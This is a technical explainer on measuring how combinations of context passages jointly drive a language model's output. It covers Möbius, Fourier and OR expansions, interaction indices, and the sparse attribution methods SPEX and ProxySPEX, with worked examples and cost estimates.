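In the examples below, the value is 1 when a mask keeps enough passages for the answer and 0 otherwise. If keeping enough passages instead raises the answer's log-odds by L, every coefficient is L times larger.

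### Terms that switch on and terms that change sign

The Möbius expansion has one term for each set S of passages:

g(v) = Σ a(S) · (product of vᵢ over the passages i in S), summed over all sets S

The product is 1 if the mask keeps every passage in S and 0 if it removes even one. For two passages, this gives g(v) = a(∅) + a(1)v₁ + a(2)v₂ + a(1,2)v₁v₂. The constant a(∅) is the value with no passages at all. To get the coefficients from the values, we compute

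a(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · g(T), summed over all subsets T of S

where |S| is the number of passages in S and g(T) is the value when the mask keeps exactly the passages in T. For a pair, this is the interaction between the two passages with everything else removed.

*Learning to Understand* (Kang, Erginbas et al., 2024) computes these coefficients for a small language model that rates film reviews, treating each word of "Her acting never fails to impress" as a unit. "Never" and "fails" each have a negative coefficient, but the pair has a large positive one. All the coefficients add up to a score of 0.98. Removing "never" removes every term that contains it, and the remaining terms add up to −0.96.

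The Fourier expansion also has one term per set, but its terms never switch off:

g(v) = Σ F(S) · (−1)^(number of passages in S that v keeps), summed over all sets S

A term contributes +F(S) if the mask keeps an even number of the passages in S, and −F(S) if it keeps an odd number. The coefficient is an average over all 2^d masks:

F(S) = average of g(v) · (−1)^(number of passages in S that v keeps)

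Both expansions reproduce any value function exactly, because each has 2^d coefficients to fit 2^d values. In the Möbius expansion, the constant matches the value with no passages. Each single-passage coefficient then corrects the value for that passage alone, each pair coefficient corrects the remaining error for that pair, and so on up to the full context.

A linear surrogate keeps only the constant and the d single-passage terms. With uniform masks and no penalty, its weights are wᵢ = −2F({i}), where F({i}) is the Fourier coefficient for passage i. These weights generally differ from the single-passage Möbius coefficients, which give the effect of adding a passage to an empty context.

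### Redundant and jointly necessary pairs

Two redundant passages, two additive ones and two jointly necessary ones get the same linear weights. The expansions tell them apart:

| Relation | Möbius form | Fourier constant | Fourier, each single passage | Fourier, pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant (OR) | v₁ + v₂ − v₁v₂ | 3/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 |
| Additive | v₁/2 + v₂/2 | 1/2 | −1/4 | 0 |
| Jointly necessary (AND) | v₁v₂ | 1/4 | −1/4 | +1/4 |

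In the Möbius form of OR, the first two terms count the fact once for each copy, and the third subtracts the extra count. The Fourier form is harder to read, but its single-passage coefficients are −1/4 in all three rows, so the relations differ only in the constant and the pair coefficient. A negative pair coefficient indicates redundancy, and a positive one indicates joint necessity.

### The film example in both forms

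In the film example, the model needs (A or A′) and B. Multiplying the Möbius form of "A or A′" by v_B gives

g(v) = v_A v_B + v_A′ v_B − v_A v_A′ v_B

| Set | Möbius coefficient | Fourier coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Empty set | 0 | 3/8 |
| A | 0 | −1/8 |
| A′ | 0 | −1/8 |
| B | 0 | −3/8 |
| A and B | 1 | 1/8 |
| A′ and B | 1 | 1/8 |
| A and A′ | 0 | −1/8 |
| A, A′ and B | −1 | 1/8 |

The Möbius form is shorter and easy to interpret. Either director passage gives the answer together with B, and having both has no further effect. But the coefficient for A and A′ is zero, because it describes a context without B, where neither passage has any effect. Searching the Möbius pairs for duplicates would therefore miss this one. The Fourier coefficient of the same pair is −1/8, because it averages over masks with and without B.

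The meaning of a Fourier coefficient's sign reverses with each passage added to the set, so a positive coefficient does not always mean joint necessity. For example, the +1/8 for all three passages corresponds to the −1 in the Möbius column.

### Long chains and many copies

A chain of m jointly necessary passages needs only one Möbius term, v₁v₂…v_m, but its Fourier expansion has 2^m terms, each of size 1/2^m. For a chain of four passages, that means one Möbius coefficient of 1 or 16 Fourier coefficients of size 1/16.

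With m copies of a fact, the Fourier form again has 2^m terms. The Möbius form has 2^m − 1, which is 31 terms for five copies and 1,023 for ten. Its coefficients are +1 for every single copy, −1 for every pair, +1 for every triple, and so on. The Fourier expansion can write parity in a single term, where the value depends on whether the number of kept passages is odd or even, but it is hard to think of a question whose answer depends on its context in that way.

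In the Fourier form, the m copies have 2^m − 1 coefficients besides the constant, all of equal size, so each accounts for an equal share of the variation. A surrogate's R² is therefore the fraction of these coefficients that it keeps. The same holds for a chain.

| Copies, or links in a chain | R² with single passages only | With pairs | With triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 1 |
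| 5 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.17 |

Pair terms fully correct the surrogate when a passage has one duplicate and work well when there are three copies, but they help little when there are ten.

Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, counted how many Möbius terms language models need in practice. They chose 10 words in each of 1,000 sentence openings, masked them in every combination, and recorded the log-odds of the next word. Depending on the model, an average of 29 to 51 of the 1,024 possible terms were larger than 5% of the largest term. The true number may be higher, because they first adjusted the recorded values by up to 4% of the total effect in a way that favoured fewer terms. The inputs were also single words from short sentences, which have less room for repetition than a set of retrieved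 documents.

Repetition is one of the exceptions that Ren and colleagues list. If a model recognises the sky from any one of many blue patches, the Möbius expansion turns that simple rule into many terms. They suggest treating the patches as a single concept, much as one could treat all copies of a fact as one passage.

### Why errors grow in the Möbius form

The Fourier terms are orthonormal. If we multiply the signs of two different sets and average over all masks, we get 0, and if we multiply a set's signs by themselves, we get 1. Each coefficient therefore describes a part of the value function that no other term can describe, and its square is that part's contribution to the variance.

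In the film example, the squares of the seven coefficients other than the constant add up to 15/64. The single passages contribute 11/64, or 11/15 of the total, which is the linear surrogate's R² of 0.73. Adding the pairs raises R² to 14/15, or 0.93, and adding the triple raises it to 1. Adding a term doesn't change the coefficients already in the surrogate.

Möbius terms overlap, since whenever the term for a larger set is on, the terms for the pairs inside it are on too. Leaving some terms out can therefore make the prediction from the rest badly wrong. With five copies of a fact, the Möbius form cut off after the pairs predicts 5 − 10 = −5 for the full context, where the true value is 1. The Fourier form cut off at the same point predicts 0.81. With a four-link chain, the Möbius form cut off after the pairs has no nonzero terms.

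Noise also affects the two forms differently. Suppose each recorded value has an independent error with variance σ². A Möbius coefficient adds and subtracts 2^|S| recorded values, so its error has variance 2^|S|·σ², as Ren and colleagues also point out. For a set of five passages, the typical error is 5.7 times that of a single value. A Fourier coefficient averages all 2^d values, which reduces the variance to σ²/2^d. If only a sample of masks is used, the coefficient is still an average, but the variance falls by less.

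Even when the model gives the same probability each time, removing text has many small, irregular effects that no short formula captures, and these act as noise. According to Kang and colleagues, who developed SPEX, the algorithm they had built for Möbius terms a year earlier failed in practice because of this amplification. SPEX uses Fourier terms instead.

One can still report the result in Möbius form, with the conversion

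a(S) = (−2)^|S| · Σ F(T), summed over all sets T that contain S

For A and A′, this gives 4 × (−1/8 + 1/8) = 0, as in the table. The factor 2^|S| magnifies errors in the Fourier coefficients, so it helps to set the small coefficients to zero first. The sum then contains only a few errors instead of thousands.

Kang and colleagues also found that a LASSO on Fourier terms up to a chosen order typically predicted held-out masks better than the usual regressions on Möbius terms. They think the properties of the Fourier transform probably explain this. Up to a given order, the two sets of terms can express the same formulas, so least squares on the same data would give identical predictions. Any difference must come from other choices in the fit, such as weighting the masks unequally or adding a penalty, which favours different formulas depending on the terms.

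### Adding OR terms

Copies of a fact take many AND terms to write, but a surrogate can also include OR terms. An OR term is on when the mask keeps at least one passage in its set, so a single term can represent any number of exact copies. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, added OR terms to explanations of deep neural networks (DNNs) in general. Their example is the sentence "I think this movie is boring and disappointing", where either adjective is enough to make the review negative.

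An expansion can also consist of OR terms alone. Its coefficients, apart from the constant, are

h(S) = −Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · g(all passages except T), summed over all subsets T of S

The OR coefficient of a single passage is its leave-one-out score. For a pair, the coefficient is the interaction between the two passages when all other passages are present, with the sign reversed. The Möbius expansion starts from an empty context and adds passages, while the OR expansion starts from the full context and removes them. Ren and colleagues describe an OR interaction as an AND interaction with the masked and unmasked states exchanged.

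In this form, the film example is

g(v) = OR(A, A′) + v_B − OR(A, A′, B)

The OR form has three terms, as many as the Möbius form. If five passages named the director, the OR form would still have three terms, but the Möbius form would have 31. For chains, the OR form is the longer of the two, and a four-link chain needs 15 OR terms.

Li and Zhang therefore use both kinds of term, splitting the value function into two parts and expanding one in AND terms and the other in OR terms. This gives twice as many coefficients as values, so many splits reproduce the data exactly. They choose the split with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients. For two exact copies, this sum is 1 for a single OR term and 3 for the Möbius form, so the copies show up as one positive OR term. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024) and *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms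 of Symbolic Interactions* (2025) use the same criterion.

The criterion does not always settle the matter. For any two passages,

v₁ + v₂ = OR(1, 2) + AND(1, 2)

because both sides are 0, 1 or 2 when the mask keeps none, one or both. Two independent passages worth 1 each therefore have a total of 2 whether we describe them as additive or as an OR plus an AND. The same kind of tie occurs when a second copy adds a little to the first. An OR term in the result is therefore not proof of duplication unless one also looks at the AND term for the same set.

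Li and Zhang's procedure also uses the value for every mask, which is feasible for 10 words but not for 98 sentences. Butler and colleagues derive a formula that converts Fourier coefficients into those of the pure OR expansion:

h(S) = −(−2)^|S| · Σ (−1)^|T| · F(T), summed over all sets T that contain S (for any S except the empty set)

For two exact copies, the pair has a coefficient of 4 × 1/4 = 1 and each single passage has a coefficient of 0, so the whole effect is in the OR term. One can thus fit a surrogate in Fourier terms and then use it to express effects relative to either the empty context or the full one.

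### Reporting scores up to a chosen order

A user may want scores for single passages and pairs but not for larger sets. Interaction indices are rules for reporting an expansion up to a chosen order, and they differ mainly in how they treat the effects of larger sets.

The **Banzhaf interaction index** is the average interaction of a set over all selections of the other passages. It is a rescaled Fourier coefficient:

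I(S) = (−2)^|S| · F(S)

For a single passage, the Banzhaf interaction index is the linear weight, −2F({i}). For a pair, it is 4F(S), which equals −1 for exact copies and +1 for two jointly necessary passages. *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (Marichal and Mathonet, 2010) describes the index as the coefficient of S in the best least-squares formula whose terms each involve at most |S| passages.

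**Faith-Banzhaf** gives all the coefficients of that best formula, including those of smaller sets. Deleting the Fourier terms above the chosen order and converting the rest to Möbius form produces these coefficients. **Faith-Shap** (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) also fits a formula by least squares, but it gives more weight to masks that keep very few or nearly all passages. It must also match the empty and full contexts exactly, so its scores add up to the total effect. **Shapley-Taylor** keeps the Möbius coefficients below the chosen order and divides every other set's coefficient equally among that set's subsets of the chosen order.

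These are the scores for the film example up to pairs:

| Index | A, and also A′ | B | A with B, and also A′ with B | A with A′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Möbius coefficients, with −1 for the triple | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| Faith-Banzhaf | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| Faith-Shap | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | −1/3 |

All four indices show A and A′ as redundant. B's score ranges from 0 to 3/4 across the indices because the last three assign some or all of its effect to the pairs. A single passage's score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the index and the order.

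Shapley-Taylor can also miss effects entirely. Tsai and colleagues give an example of 11 people working on a task that needs at least two. Each person contributes 1, but each pair loses 0.2 through friction, so the total with all 11 present is 0. Shapley-Taylor, computed up to pairs, then gives 0 to every person and every pair, while Faith-Shap gives 0.95 to each person and −0.191 to each pair.

The scores also depend on the share of passages that the masks keep. Marichal and Mathonet extend the Banzhaf index to rates other than one half. If each passage stays with probability p, the index of a set S is Σ a(T)·p^(|T|−|S|), summed over all sets T that contain S. For A and A′, this is −p. It approaches the Möbius coefficient of 0 when the masks remove almost everything and is −1/2 when p is one half. It approaches −1 when the masks keep almost everything, which makes the masked prompts most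 similar to the user's prompt.

They also give an example in which the average hides an interaction. Suppose that any two of three passages are enough for the answer. Two passages are then jointly necessary when the third is missing (an interaction of +1) and redundant when it is present (−1). If each passage is included with probability p, the index for each pair is 1 − 2p, which is 0 when a fair coin toss decides inclusion. Only the Fourier coefficient for all three passages shows that they interact.

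### The cost of listing every set

A regression can estimate interaction terms the same way it estimates the weights of a linear surrogate, with one extra column for each set of passages. But with d passages, the number of sets of up to k passages grows roughly as d^k. For 100 passages, there are 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and about 3.9 million sets of four.

Some indices list every set, and Kang and colleagues computed these only where it was feasible. On film reviews, they fitted all terms up to order four for texts of at most 15 words, up to order three for at most 31, and up to order two for at most 63.

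By the rule for LASSO, the number of model runs needed grows with the logarithm of the number of columns. With 100 passages, there are 166,750 single passages, pairs and triples, but the logarithm of 166,750 is only 2.6 times that of 100. The number of terms that matter also goes up, though, since a four-link chain has 4 single-passage Fourier terms but 15 in all.

Storage and computing time are harder to limit. With 20,000 masks, a regression on all sets of up to three passages would need a table of 3.3 billion entries. Estimating each Fourier coefficient separately, as an average over the same masks, would avoid the table but still require checking every set. With so many sets, chance alone would produce a coefficient about four and a half standard errors from zero, so a real combination would need a larger coefficient to stand out.

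## How can a sparse transform find the combinations that matter?

Listing every set is wasteful if nearly all the coefficients are close to zero. With 100 passages, there are about 79 million sets of up to five, of which perhaps a hundred matter. A sparse transform uses masks chosen so that one can work out the large coefficients from the recorded values without checking every set.

The idea is related to group testing. In 1943 Robert Dorfman noted that an army testing soldiers for syphilis could save tests by pooling their blood samples, since one negative result clears everyone in the pool. Similarly, removing a group of passages switches off every Möbius term whose set includes any of them, because a term is on only when the mask keeps its whole set.

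Suppose only one Möbius coefficient besides the constant is nonzero, and its set contains just one of six passages. Removing the passages one at a time takes six runs. Three runs are enough if they remove the groups {1, 2, 3, 4}, {1, 2, 5, 6} and {1, 3, 5}, because each passage produces a different pattern of changes in the value. For an unknown set of up to t passages among n, the number of removals needed grows roughly as t log n.

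### The sparse Möbius algorithm

In *Learning to Understand*, Kang and colleagues extended this to many coefficients at once. Their algorithm picks b groups of passages and removes them in every combination, which takes 2^b masks. A small Möbius transform of the recorded values then gives 2^b readings, each the sum of the coefficients in one bin. A bin holds the coefficients of all the sets that have members in the same groups.

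In the film example, the answer needs B and at least one of A and A′. If A and A′ are the two groups and B is always kept, the value is 0 when both groups are missing and 1 for the other three masks.

- The bin for sets with A but not A′ has a reading of 1 − 0 = 1.
- The bin for sets with A′ but not A also has a reading of 1.
- The bin for sets with both has a reading of 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1.
- The bin for sets with neither has a reading of 0.

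These are the three nonzero coefficients of the example, each alone in its bin. To find out what else the sets contain, the algorithm repeats the masks with more passages removed. Removing B as well makes all the readings 0, so all three sets contain B. If a bin holds one nonzero coefficient, an extra removal either leaves its reading unchanged or makes it 0. Any other change means several coefficients share the bin.

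The algorithm separates coefficients that share a bin by grouping them in more than one way. Kang and colleagues illustrate this with four coefficients from the film review "Her acting never fails to impress". Two of them share a bin in the first grouping, but one of these is alone in the second. The algorithm finds that one first, then subtracts it from the shared bin to get the other. Counting the extra removals needed to identify the sets, this takes 56 runs, compared with 64 for the full table of six words. With longer inputs, the algorithm needs far fewer runs than the full table. In a simulation with 1,000 inputs and 100 nonzero coefficients, it recovered the function exactly from on the order of 100,000 of the 2^1000 possible masks.

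Kang and colleagues prove that the number of runs grows as O(Kt log n), where K is the number of nonzero coefficients and t is the largest number of passages in any of their sets. For K = 100, t = 5 and n = 100, Kt log₂ n is about 3,300, though the O notation omits a constant factor. The theorem is asymptotic in n and K, and it assumes that the sets with nonzero coefficients are drawn at random from all sets of at most t passages.

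Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the important combinations in real data are often related, since words that interact strongly as a pair are likely to appear in important triples too. Copies of a fact are an extreme case, because every combination of the copies has a nonzero coefficient.

### Why noise defeats it

The proof covers noise that is added to the readings after the transform, with the same variance for every bin. With a language model, the irregularities are instead in the recorded values, and the Möbius form amplifies them. With eight groups, the error of a reading can be 16 times that of a single recorded value, which explains the practical failure that Kang and colleagues report in the SPEX paper.

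In *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials*, Erginbas, Kang and colleagues (2026) removed the assumption about random sets, which they call restrictive. Their adaptive algorithm uses the earlier results to choose each mask. It repeatedly splits the possible sets into those with and without a member in some group, and abandons any branch whose coefficients sum to zero. The number of runs grows as Kt log(n/t) in the notation used here. The paper leaves noisy values as an open problem.

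This algorithm also has trouble with exact copies, because it assumes that the coefficients in a branch never cancel. In the film example, the sets that contain A are {A, B} and {A, A′, B}, and their coefficients, 1 and −1, sum to zero. If the algorithm splits on A first, it drops every set with A and wrongly reports that the answer needs A′ and B. Removing one copy at a time is misleading for the same reason, because the leave-one-out score of A is this same sum.

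### How SPEX sorts combinations into bins

SPEX uses Fourier terms, which keep the noise small, and builds its bins from parity instead of membership. It draws b random selections, each containing about half the passages. Each of the 2^b subsets of these selections gives one mask, which keeps the passages that appear in an odd number of the selections in that subset.

A small Fourier transform of the 2^b recorded values gives 2^b readings, each the sum of the coefficients in one bin. Whether a set has an even or odd number of passages in each of the b selections determines its bin.

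With b = 8 there are 256 bins, and with 100 passages a typical bin holds about 5 × 10^27 sets, nearly all with coefficients close to zero. Any two given sets share a bin with probability 1/256. If 100 coefficients are large and their sets are unrelated, roughly two-thirds of them have no other large coefficient in their bin. SPEX uses three independent groupings, and only about 3% of the large coefficients would share a bin with another large one in all three.

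Each reading averages 256 recorded values, so its error is only a sixteenth of theirs.

A reading shows that a bin contains a large coefficient, but not which set of passages it belongs to. To identify the set, SPEX records the values again with shifted masks. A shift flips some passages in every mask, so that a mask that kept such a passage now removes it, and vice versa. The coefficient of a set changes sign in the new readings if the shift flips an odd number of its passages. Flipping a single passage therefore reverses the sign of the reading if that passage is in the dominant set, and leaves it unchanged otherwise.

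### A decoding with four passages

Suppose a context has four passages, and the value is 12 when a mask keeps both passages 2 and 4, and 0 otherwise. The pair {2, 4} then has a Fourier coefficient of 12/4 = 3.

Take two selections, {1, 2} and {1, 4}. Combining them gives four masks, which keep nothing, {1, 2}, {1, 4} and {2, 4}. Passage 1 is missing from the last one because it is in both selections. We look at the bin for sets that have an odd number of passages in each selection. It holds {1}, {1, 3}, {2, 4} and {2, 3, 4}. Its reading is

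(first value − second value − third value + fourth value) / 4

The table shows this reading for the original masks and after flipping each passage in turn. The last column repeats the calculation for a case in which keeping passage 1 also adds 0.8 to the value.

| Passage flipped | Passages kept in the four masks | Values | Reading | Reading if passage 1 adds 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none; 1, 2; 1, 4; 2, 4 | 0, 0, 0, 12 | 3 | 2.6 |
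| 1 | 1; 2; 4; 1, 2, 4 | 0, 0, 0, 12 | 3 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 2; 1; 1, 2, 4; 4 | 0, 0, 12, 0 | −3 | −3.4 |
| 3 | 3; 1, 2, 3; 1, 3, 4; 2, 3, 4 | 0, 0, 0, 12 | 3 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 4; 1, 2, 4; 1; 2 | 0, 12, 0, 0 | −3 | −3.4 |

The sign reverses when we flip passage 2 or passage 4, so we can identify {2, 4} as the dominant set without comparing it with the other sets in the bin.

The small effect of passage 1 changes the sizes of the readings but not their signs, so the decoding still gives {2, 4}. Averaging the five readings after correcting the two reversed signs gives a coefficient of 3.08, close to the true value of 3. The signs become unreliable only when the other coefficients in the bin together are about as large as the dominant one.

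The same runs also decode the other bins, which hold the constant and the single-passage coefficients for 2 and 4. The table lists 20 masks, but only 12 are distinct. That is most of the 16 possible masks, so the method saves very little at this size.

### What the error-correcting code saves

Flipping passages one at a time takes n shifts for n passages, but flipping them in groups takes fewer. If we knew that the dominant set was a single passage out of four, two shifts would be enough to identify it: flip 3 and 4 together, then 2 and 4 together. No reversal means the dominant passage is 1, a reversal only in the second shift means it is 2, a reversal only in the first means it is 3, and reversals in both mean it is 4.

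Such a short code is ambiguous for larger sets. The first of these shifts flips one member of {2, 4}, which reverses the sign. The second flips both, so the sign stays the same. Passage 3 alone would give the same two signs.

SPEX therefore takes its groups from a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code. With these groups, any two different sets of up to t passages give different patterns of signs. This takes about t log₂ n shifts for n passages. With t = 5, SPEX uses 40 shifts for 100 passages and 55 for 1,000.

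Ordinarily, a sender transmits a message followed by check digits, which the receiver uses to correct errors. In SPEX, the message has one digit per passage, which is 1 if the passage belongs to the set and 0 if it doesn't. The signs supply the check digits, but SPEX doesn't have the message, so it starts with all zeros and uses the decoder to correct the errors. Each passage in the set counts as one error because its digit should be 1.

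A misread sign also counts as an error, and the code is guaranteed to correct up to t errors in total. With t = 5, the guarantee allows up to three misread signs for a pair and none for a set of five, and it does not cover sets of six. SPEX can sometimes go beyond this limit because it also tries reversing the least certain signs, which come from the readings closest to zero.

Some bins have no dominant coefficient, but the decoder may still return a set for them, so SPEX checks whether the decoded set belongs to the bin it came from. A random wrong set would pass this check only one time in 256. SPEX also requires the readings to closely match the set's sign pattern.

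The remaining steps are like those for Möbius terms. SPEX estimates the coefficient by averaging the sign-corrected readings, subtracts it from the set's bin in all three groupings, and decodes those bins again. A coefficient previously hidden by a larger one may now be the largest in its bin. Kang and colleagues call this message passing because estimates go back and forth between bins and coefficients. The process stops when no bin yields a new coefficient.

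### The number of model runs

SPEX has three main settings. C is the number of independent groupings, b sets the number of bins in each, and t is the number of errors the code can correct. Kang and colleagues use C = 3, b = 8 and t = 5. They took C = 3 from earlier work on sparse transforms, and chose t = 5 because the sets with large coefficients usually had fewer than five members.

SPEX needs roughly C · 2^b · t · log₂ n model runs. For n = 100 passages, with C = 3, b = 8 and t = 5, that is about 25,500 runs. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite with 32 to 256 runs, so SPEX needs about 100 to 800 times as many.

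The formula slightly underestimates the count, because BCH codes come only in certain lengths and SPEX also needs the unshifted masks. For 100 passages, the actual count is 3 × 256 × 41 = 31,488. The table gives the actual counts for other settings.

| b | Bins in each grouping | Runs for 37–92 passages | Runs for 93–215 passages | Runs for 974–1,992 passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 1,728 | 1,968 | 2,688 |
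| 6 | 64 | 6,912 | 7,872 | 10,752 |
| 8 | 256 | 27,648 | 31,488 | 43,008 |

Going from 100 passages to 1,000 increases the number of runs by only about a third. With single-passage shifts, it would rise from about 78,000 to 769,000 at b = 8. Adding bins increases the number of runs much faster, since each increase of b by one doubles it. A user who can make only a limited number of runs can lower b, but then more of the large coefficients share bins.

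SPEX fixes all its masks in advance, so the model runs can be done in parallel. This saves time but not compute. Butler and colleagues developed ProxySPEX because they consider about 20,000 runs too much compute for large models.

### When few coefficients are large, and when they are not

SPEX assumes that only a few sets have large coefficients and that those sets are small. Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) call these assumptions sparsity and low-degreeness in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*. Kang and colleagues warn that SPEX can fail without sparsity. They left a theoretical analysis of SPEX to future work, so SPEX has no counterpart to the theorem for the Möbius algorithm.

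Some evidence supports sparsity. In *Learning to Understand*, Kang and colleagues computed every Möbius coefficient for three models with about 20 inputs each. A few thousand coefficients, out of roughly a million, were enough to reproduce the outputs almost perfectly. Longer inputs have too many coefficients to compute them all. On HotpotQA contexts of 64 to 127 sentences, SPEX found 73 coefficients on average. On film reviews, it found 370 for the shortest texts and 82 for those over 1,000 words.

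The low counts for long texts include only the combinations SPEX could decode, and its fit got worse as the reviews got longer. I would therefore not take these counts as proof that the models used only a few combinations.

**Long chains and many copies.** If a chain of m passages, or a set of m copies of a fact, has an effect of size L, the Fourier form spreads that effect over about 2^m coefficients of size L/2^m. Erginbas and colleagues prefer the Möbius form because the number of Fourier coefficients grows this quickly for chains.

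The estimate that two-thirds of the coefficients would be alone in their bins also doesn't apply here, because it assumed unrelated sets and these sets are all the combinations of the same m passages. In any one grouping, either all these combinations fall into different bins or none has a bin to itself. The next table shows how often they separate with b = 8, and how large the coefficients are when L is 10.

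| Links or copies (m) | Size of each coefficient | All separate in a given grouping | All separate in at least one of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 4 | 0.63 | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 6 | 0.16 | 77% | 99% |
| 8 | 0.04 | 29% | 64% |
| 10 | 0.01 | never | never |

Now suppose the recorded values have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, so each reading has an error of about 0.06. For a chain of four passages, the coefficients are ten times this error, and SPEX would read the signs correctly. For a chain of six, they are 2.5 times the error, and on average fewer than one of the 40 signs would be wrong. The code isn't guaranteed to recover the set of all six passages, but the smaller sets account for nearly all of the variation. For a chain of eight, the coefficients are smaller than the error. About 11 of the 40 signs would be wrong, and the code can correct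 at most five, so SPEX would probably miss the chain even if the bins separated perfectly.

When a fact has ten copies, about 31 of the 31,488 masks remove all ten on average, so the recorded values contain evidence of the fact. But the Fourier form spreads this evidence over 1,023 tiny coefficients that SPEX cannot decode.

**Diffuse use of the context.** Suppose that each of 1,000 words adds the same small amount to the value. A linear surrogate describes this function perfectly, because there are no interactions. SPEX, however, has to recover 1,000 equal coefficients using only 256 bins. In each grouping, only about 20 of the words would be alone in a bin, so the subtraction would have few coefficients to start from. A model that judges the tone of a long review from many mildly positive words may come close to this case. So might a summary that draws a little from every paragraph, although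 with 100 or 200 passages the bins would be much less crowded.

In less extreme cases, a few combinations matter strongly and hundreds of others matter slightly. SPEX may find the important ones, but the small coefficients add noise to every bin and cause it to misread signs. Testing the surrogate on fresh random masks would show that it leaves much of the variation unexplained, but not whether the cause is a long chain, a group of copies or many small effects.

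### When the context has few passages

With at most 14 passages, one can run every mask and compute all the value function's coefficients exactly, without bins or codes. This takes at most 16,384 runs, fewer than the 21,504 that SPEX uses for 12 to 36 passages.

For somewhat longer contexts, Kang and colleagues suggest using the LASSO on all Fourier terms up to a chosen order. This works with ordinary random masks, and the user can choose how many to run. For 20 passages, the terms up to order three make only 1,350 columns, which is easy to handle. Their code includes a faster solver, and they say a more refined version of SPEX would choose between the two approaches based on the number of passages and the expected order.

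LASSO needs roughly k log d runs, where d is now the number of columns. If 50 of the 1,350 terms matter, that is about 360 runs. This estimate leaves out a constant, so the true number could be several times higher, but it would still be far fewer runs than SPEX needs.

Many retrieval systems give the model 10 or 20 documents, so this option is realistic if each document counts as one passage. It also avoids the limit on bins, so eight copies no longer have to fall into different bins. However, its order is fixed, and terms up to order three miss most of the effect of ten copies, no matter how many masks one runs.

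## Can the combinations be found with fewer model calls?

SPEX needs about 31,000 model runs for 100 passages, partly because its decoder works only with specially built masks. ProxySPEX, by Butler and colleagues, uses ordinary random masks. It trains a small model, the proxy, to predict how the language model responds to each mask. It then extracts the important combinations from the proxy without running the language model again.

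### The four steps of ProxySPEX

1. Draw masks uniformly at random, as ContextCite does, and record the value function for each.
2. Fit gradient boosted trees to these records, using cross-validation to choose settings such as the depth of the trees.
3. Compute the Fourier coefficients of the fitted trees exactly and keep only the largest. In tests on film reviews and image captions, about 200 were enough to match the fit of the full set.
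4. Optionally, re-estimate the remaining coefficients by regression on the recorded values, if this lowers the cross-validation error.

For n passages, Butler and colleagues use α · n · log₂ n masks, with α set to 2, 4, 6 or 8. With 100 passages, that is 1,329 to 5,315 runs, or 4% to 17% of what SPEX needs. Even the lowest figure is more than five times the maximum in the ContextCite tests, which used 32 to 256 runs.

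The formula is a rule of thumb from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. It has the same form as the k log d rule for LASSO, assuming the number of large coefficients is proportional to n. Because of the factor n, the saving shrinks as contexts get longer. For 1,000 passages, α = 8 would require about 80,000 runs, more than the 43,008 that SPEX needs at its usual settings.

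Random masks can also be reused. Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to 300,000 training runs that other researchers had already recorded for an image classifier, treating 50,000 training images as passages. This gives an α of only 0.38.

ProxySPEX takes time to fit its trees, and SPEX is often faster for the same number of masks. But SPEX needs more masks to reach the same R². Including the time for model runs, ProxySPEX was about three times as fast as SPEX with a small sentiment classifier and five times as fast with CLIP, a larger model that compares images with text.

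### How a tree represents a combination

A regression tree predicts a value through a series of yes/no tests, each on whether the mask keeps a certain passage. A greedy procedure fits the tree by choosing the passage whose presence best separates high values from low ones, splitting the masks on that passage, and repeating this within each group.

In the film example, where the answer needs B and at least one of A and A′, the tree first tests for B, which alone accounts for 60% of the variation. If B is missing, the tree predicts 0. If B is present, A and A′ are tied for the next test, so suppose the tree tests for A. If A is present, it predicts 1. Otherwise it tests for A′ and predicts 1 if A′ is present and 0 if it is missing. This tree has four end points, called leaves, and reproduces all eight values.

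Gorji, Amrollahi and Krause (2025), in *SHAP values via sparse Fourier representation*, supplied the algorithm that ProxySPEX uses to turn trees into Fourier coefficients. It starts at the leaves and works upwards. At a test on passage i, let F₀(S) be the coefficient of a set S in the branch without i, and F₁(S) its coefficient in the branch with i. The combined coefficients are then

F(S) = (F₀(S) + F₁(S)) / 2 and F(S with i added) = (F₀(S) − F₁(S)) / 2

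| Part of the tree | Coefficients |
|---|---|
| Test on A′ | constant 1/2; A′ −1/2 |
| Test on A and everything below it | constant 3/4; A, A′ and the pair A, A′ −1/4 each |
| Whole tree, starting with B | constant 3/8; B −3/8; A, A′ and the pair A, A′ −1/8 each; A with B, A′ with B and all three +1/8 each |

The last row matches the exact Fourier expansion of the film example.

An answer may depend on several groups of passages whose effects add up, which a single tree represents poorly. Gradient boosting adds together many trees, fitting each one to the errors left by the sum of the earlier ones. Butler and colleagues try 500 to 5,000 trees, with maximum depth set to three, five or unlimited. A tree of depth five can only represent interactions among up to five passages. Random forests, which average separately fitted trees, did worse in their tests.

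### The hierarchy assumption

A greedy tree can find a combination only if some passage in it has a visible effect before the tree has tested the others. ProxySPEX therefore assumes hierarchy, meaning that when a set of passages has a large coefficient, its smaller subsets do too.

Butler and colleagues measure this with the direct subset rate, which is computed over the k sets with the largest coefficients. Each set's score is the fraction of its subsets missing exactly one member that are also among the k. The empty set scores 1, and the rate is the average score. In their example, the four largest coefficients belong to the empty set, {1}, {2} and {1, 3}. The first three sets score 1. The pair {1, 3} scores 1/2, because {1} is among the four but {3} is not. The rate is 3.5/4, or 87.5%.

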